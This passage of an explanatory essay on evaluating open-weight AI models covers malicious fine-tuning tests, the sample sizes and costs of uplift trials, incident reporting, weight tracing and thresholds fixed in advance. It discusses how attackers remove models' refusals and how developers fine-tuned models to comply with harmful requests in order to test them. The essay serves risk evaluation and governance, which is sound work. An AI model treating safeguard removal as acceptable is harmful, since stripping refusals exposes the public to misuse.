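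Even a complete curve covers only the methods the developer tried. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che and colleagues, 2025) explains that testing a model with any particular set of prompts gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. The same is true of any set of training methods.

Developers could reduce this problem by letting outsiders fine-tune the model before releasing its weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by Thinking Machines, which made the open-weight model Inkling, describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary online access and open weights. Users train the model on the company's servers, so the company can monitor them and revoke their access.

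If 20 skilled teams had a few months of this access and none beat the developer's own score, the developer could say with 95% confidence that a similar team has less than a 14% chance of beating it. This bound would not be very reassuring if many more teams tried after release, but it would replace a guess about outsiders' ability with a measurement. If several teams did beat that score, the developer would find out while it could still withhold the weights.

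### Trials with a fine-tuned model

Active Site's trial was too small to settle whether AI had helped, and nobody appears to have run a comparable one with a maliciously fine-tuned model.

A trial of what open weights add would need at least three groups. Comparing the fine-tuned open-weight model with the internet alone would measure how much the model helps. Comparing it with a safeguarded closed model would show how much an attacker gains from a model that never refuses. If the two AI groups did equally well and beat the internet group, AI would have made the task easier, but the open-weight model would have added nothing to what closed models already allow. Measuring what one more release adds would require a fourth group with the best existing open-weight model.

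Such a trial would have to be large because so few novices finish. In Active Site's trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Suppose that a fine-tuned model would double this to 13.2%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two completion rates, the number of people needed in each group is about

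$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0616+0.1146)}{0.066^2} \approx 317$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Three groups of 317 make 951 people, compared with a total of 153 in Active Site's trial. The calculation needs no allowance for dropouts, because Hong and colleagues counted them as failures in the 6.6%. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant, so a trial of 951 people would cost about $11.8 million at the same rate. The real cost might be lower, since some expenses don't grow with the number of participants.

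Other completion rates would require very different numbers.

| Completion rates to distinguish | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 6.6% and 19.8% | about 100 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | about 317 |
| 6.6% and 9.4% | about 1,500 |
| 13.2% and 19.8% | about 490 |
| 25% and 50% | about 55 |

The third row uses the 1.42-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. Detecting an effect that small would take a very large trial. The fourth row could apply to a comparison of two AI models, if the closed model doubled the internet group's completion rate and the open-weight model tripled it. That trial would need about 490 people in each group, even though the open-weight model was very helpful.

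If participants had more than eight weeks and a quarter of the internet group finished, researchers would need only 55 people in each group to detect a doubling (last row). Running the trial for longer may therefore be better value than recruiting hundreds more people. Making the tasks easier would also raise the completion rate, but researchers would learn less about the steps that stop real attackers.

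A large trial would be informative even if it found no difference. With 317 people in each group and 6.6% of each group finishing, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points. Sceptics could then say that a doubling of the completion rate was unlikely.

A trial's results also depend on the participants' starting skills. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's route to harm to a partly built ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. Novices start with few rungs, so a trial limited to them would provide little evidence about people with some training. Including experienced laboratory workers would help test the sceptics' claim that people who can do everything else rarely lack what a model provides. That claim would be wrong if many of these workers failed without AI but succeeded with it.

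Law and ethics prevent the most realistic trials. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, which is why Active Site used a harmless virus. They could keep a maliciously fine-tuned model on a secure server and let participants use it only under supervision, but the participants would leave with whatever they learned. A team that found a model very helpful might have to withhold details, which would make its result harder to check. In cybersecurity, researchers could run trials much more cheaply on simulated networks, but testing volunteers against a real company would require its permission, and defenders who know about a test may behave differently.

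Keeping AI away from the internet group is also becoming harder. Active Site blocked language models on participants' devices and on its network, but four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI to study. As websites build AI into their ordinary services, an internet group without AI will become less representative of what people would use if they didn't have an open-weight model.

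Trials can improve estimates of how much a model helps somebody who tries to cause harm, although a student volunteer may give up sooner than a determined attacker would. No trial can measure how many people want to cause harm, so estimating the total harm also requires evidence about how often people try.

### Incident reports

Evidence about real attacks has to come mainly from police, companies and others who investigate them. To be useful, investigators would need to record the exact version of the model and whether anyone had removed its refusals, trained it further or given it new scaffolding. They would also need to record what the attacker obtained from the model, what other help the attacker had and how far the attack got. Without a record of that other help, nobody could estimate how much the model added. No public register appears to collect all this information for open-weight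 models.

Investigators who have the weights may be able to trace them. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Developers can also add watermarks, which are hidden identifying marks. Users can switch off watermarks that depend on separate software. Watermarks can instead be built into the weights, but it is hard to make one that survives alteration and also goes unnoticed. None of these methods can establish how much the model contributed to the attack, which investigators would have to work out from saved conversations or interviews.

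Good records could provide an answer fairly quickly for frequent crimes. Suppose investigators examined 100 serious intrusions involving open-weight models and found that in 95 of them the attackers had only removed the model's refusals. Training in new dangerous skills would then look like a minor part of the present problem. If most attackers had instead used specially trained models or advanced scaffolding, tests without these would be missing an important part of the risk.

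Catastrophes are too rare for this approach. If they happen independently at an average rate of $r$ a year, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about $3/r$ years without one. The estimate of 100,000 additional deaths a year corresponds to roughly 0.0033 pandemics a year, so ruling it out would take about 900 years, even if investigators never missed a case.

Records of failed attempts could help much sooner than counts of successful attacks. If only one attempt in 300 succeeded, the same rate of successful attacks would imply about one attempt a year. Three years without a recorded attempt would then be fairly strong evidence that the estimate was too high, provided that the authorities detected nearly all attempts. But failed attempts are easier to hide, and the police may have good reasons not to publish the details.

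### Thresholds fixed in advance

A retest can't settle whether a model is dangerous unless people know what score would count as dangerous. *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, a Redwood researcher's review of OpenAI's results, gives about a 25% chance that the model would in retrospect count as "High". Nobody outside OpenAI can properly check that forecast, because the company has not published its criteria for "High".

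METR would prefer that developers publish thresholds and not revise them for each new model, but it accepts that this is difficult when developers add new benchmarks. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and share each update with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses it.

Active Site's trial shows the benefit of deciding such things in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure beforehand, so readers know that the comparison of people who completed all three core tasks was planned. A team that chose its main measure afterwards could have led with the most favourable result, which was better performance in cell culture among regular attenders. But publishing a threshold does not show that it is in the right place. Only trials or real incidents can show whether models just above it help people more than models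 just below it.

Thinking Machines, which ran one of the few such tests since OpenAI's, has not yet reached this stage. It fine-tuned Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, but does not describe training them in dangerous skills. It found no new uplift on its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tests. Four outside organisations also tested for various kinds of harm. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. It plans to publish a fuller framework that includes the conditions under which it would stop widening access.

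Better reporting would make tests like these easier to repeat. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for three closed models, o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports were among the most detailed available, but all three could be improved, and each contained useful details that the others lacked.

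Most developers of open-weight models do far less. In a RAND paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four approaches to evaluation. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

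Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. By that standard, requiring a $12 million trial before every release would make little sense. Recording scores at several levels of fine-tuning effort would cost much less, because the evaluators are already training the model.

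Governments could require some of this work. The EU's AI Act already obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's new voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models. However, American officials have tested at least one such model, Kimi K3, before the planned release of its weights.

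Few developers have run malicious fine-tuning tests on their models, which will limit what anyone can learn later. Evaluators can still fine-tune an old model and measure what it can do, but if its developer never ran such a test, they have no earlier estimate to compare with the result. gpt-oss-120b has an earlier estimate, and its 24-month retest is due in August 2027.
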